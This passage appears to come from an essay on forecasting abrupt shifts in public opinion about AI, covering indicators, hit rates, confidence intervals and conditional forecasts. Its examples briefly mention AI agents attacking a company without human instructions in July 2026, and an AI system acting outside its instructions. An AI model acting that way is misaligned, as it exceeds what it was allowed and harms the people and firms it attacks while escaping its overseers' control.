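Party agreement is plausibly linked to sudden change because opposite movements in the two parties cancel out in a national poll, as they have since 2023. A pending bill is also plausibly linked, because it lets lawmakers use a policy window before it closes. So is a large gap between what people think and what they believe others think, which could close quickly after a referendum. Cotra would prefer to measure salience by AI's typical rank among issues, because so few people name it first, but she knows of no regular poll that collects such rankings.

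None of the four has a tested hit rate or false-alarm rate for abrupt shifts in opinion on AI, and neither do early-warning signals. Studying only famous shifts can't establish these rates, because it shows whether an indicator was present when opinion shifted but not how often it appeared when opinion didn't. A researcher could instead take every question in an archive such as the General Social Survey, record the indicator for each year, and only then check which years had a shift.

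The small number of past shifts would still be a problem. If an indicator had appeared before three of five shifts, its measured hit rate would be 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. In the invented example, the probability of a shift could then be anywhere from 5 per cent, which would make the indicator useless, to 25 per cent, even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly.

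### Forecasting a date and forecasting what follows an event

A forecast that opinion will shift next year combines a guess about events with a guess about how people would respond to them:

P(shift) = P(event) × P(shift | event) + P(no event) × P(shift | no event).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a serious AI accident would have a 30 per cent chance of shifting opinion abruptly, and that the chance of such a shift without an accident is 2 per cent. If the chance of an accident next year is 20 per cent, the chance of a shift is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 7.6 per cent. If a forecaster can't say whether the chance of an accident is 5 or 40 per cent, the chance of a shift could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 per cent, though the 30 per cent estimate stays the same.

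A conditional forecast gives a probability for what will happen *if* a named event occurs, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict accidents or leaks. The forecaster can also draw some evidence from past reactions to comparable events, such as the nuclear accidents. If the event doesn't occur by the deadline, the forecast isn't scored. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have said that if a whistleblower revealed a dangerous AI system, 20 per cent of Americans would name AI as the top problem within a month. That forecast would still be useful even if the leak came years later than in their story.

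The break-ins of July 2026 show how a test would work. Suppose someone had predicted in June that, if AI agents attacked a company without human instructions, the share of voters who think AI could get out of control would rise by at least 10 points between August 2025 and October 2026. The attack happened, and the share stayed at about 62 per cent. A forecaster who had given the rise a probability of 80 per cent would have scored 0.64, and one who had given it 10 per cent would have scored 0.01.

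Forecasters need to define both the event and the response exactly in advance. "A major AI incident" could cover almost anything, and a forecaster could later decide that the break-ins hadn't been major because too few people had noticed them. A better definition would specify, for example, a death that a court or government agency attributes to an AI system acting outside its instructions, and a particular poll question asked within three months.

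Conditional forecasts estimate how likely one event is if another happens, not whether one causes the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of an abrupt shift in any year when 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. Part of the reason is that so many people would march only if opinion were already moving, so organisers who took the 40 per cent as the effect of holding a march would overestimate it. To estimate that effect, researchers need something that changes turnout without directly changing opinion, such as the rain that kept some people away from the Tea Party rallies.
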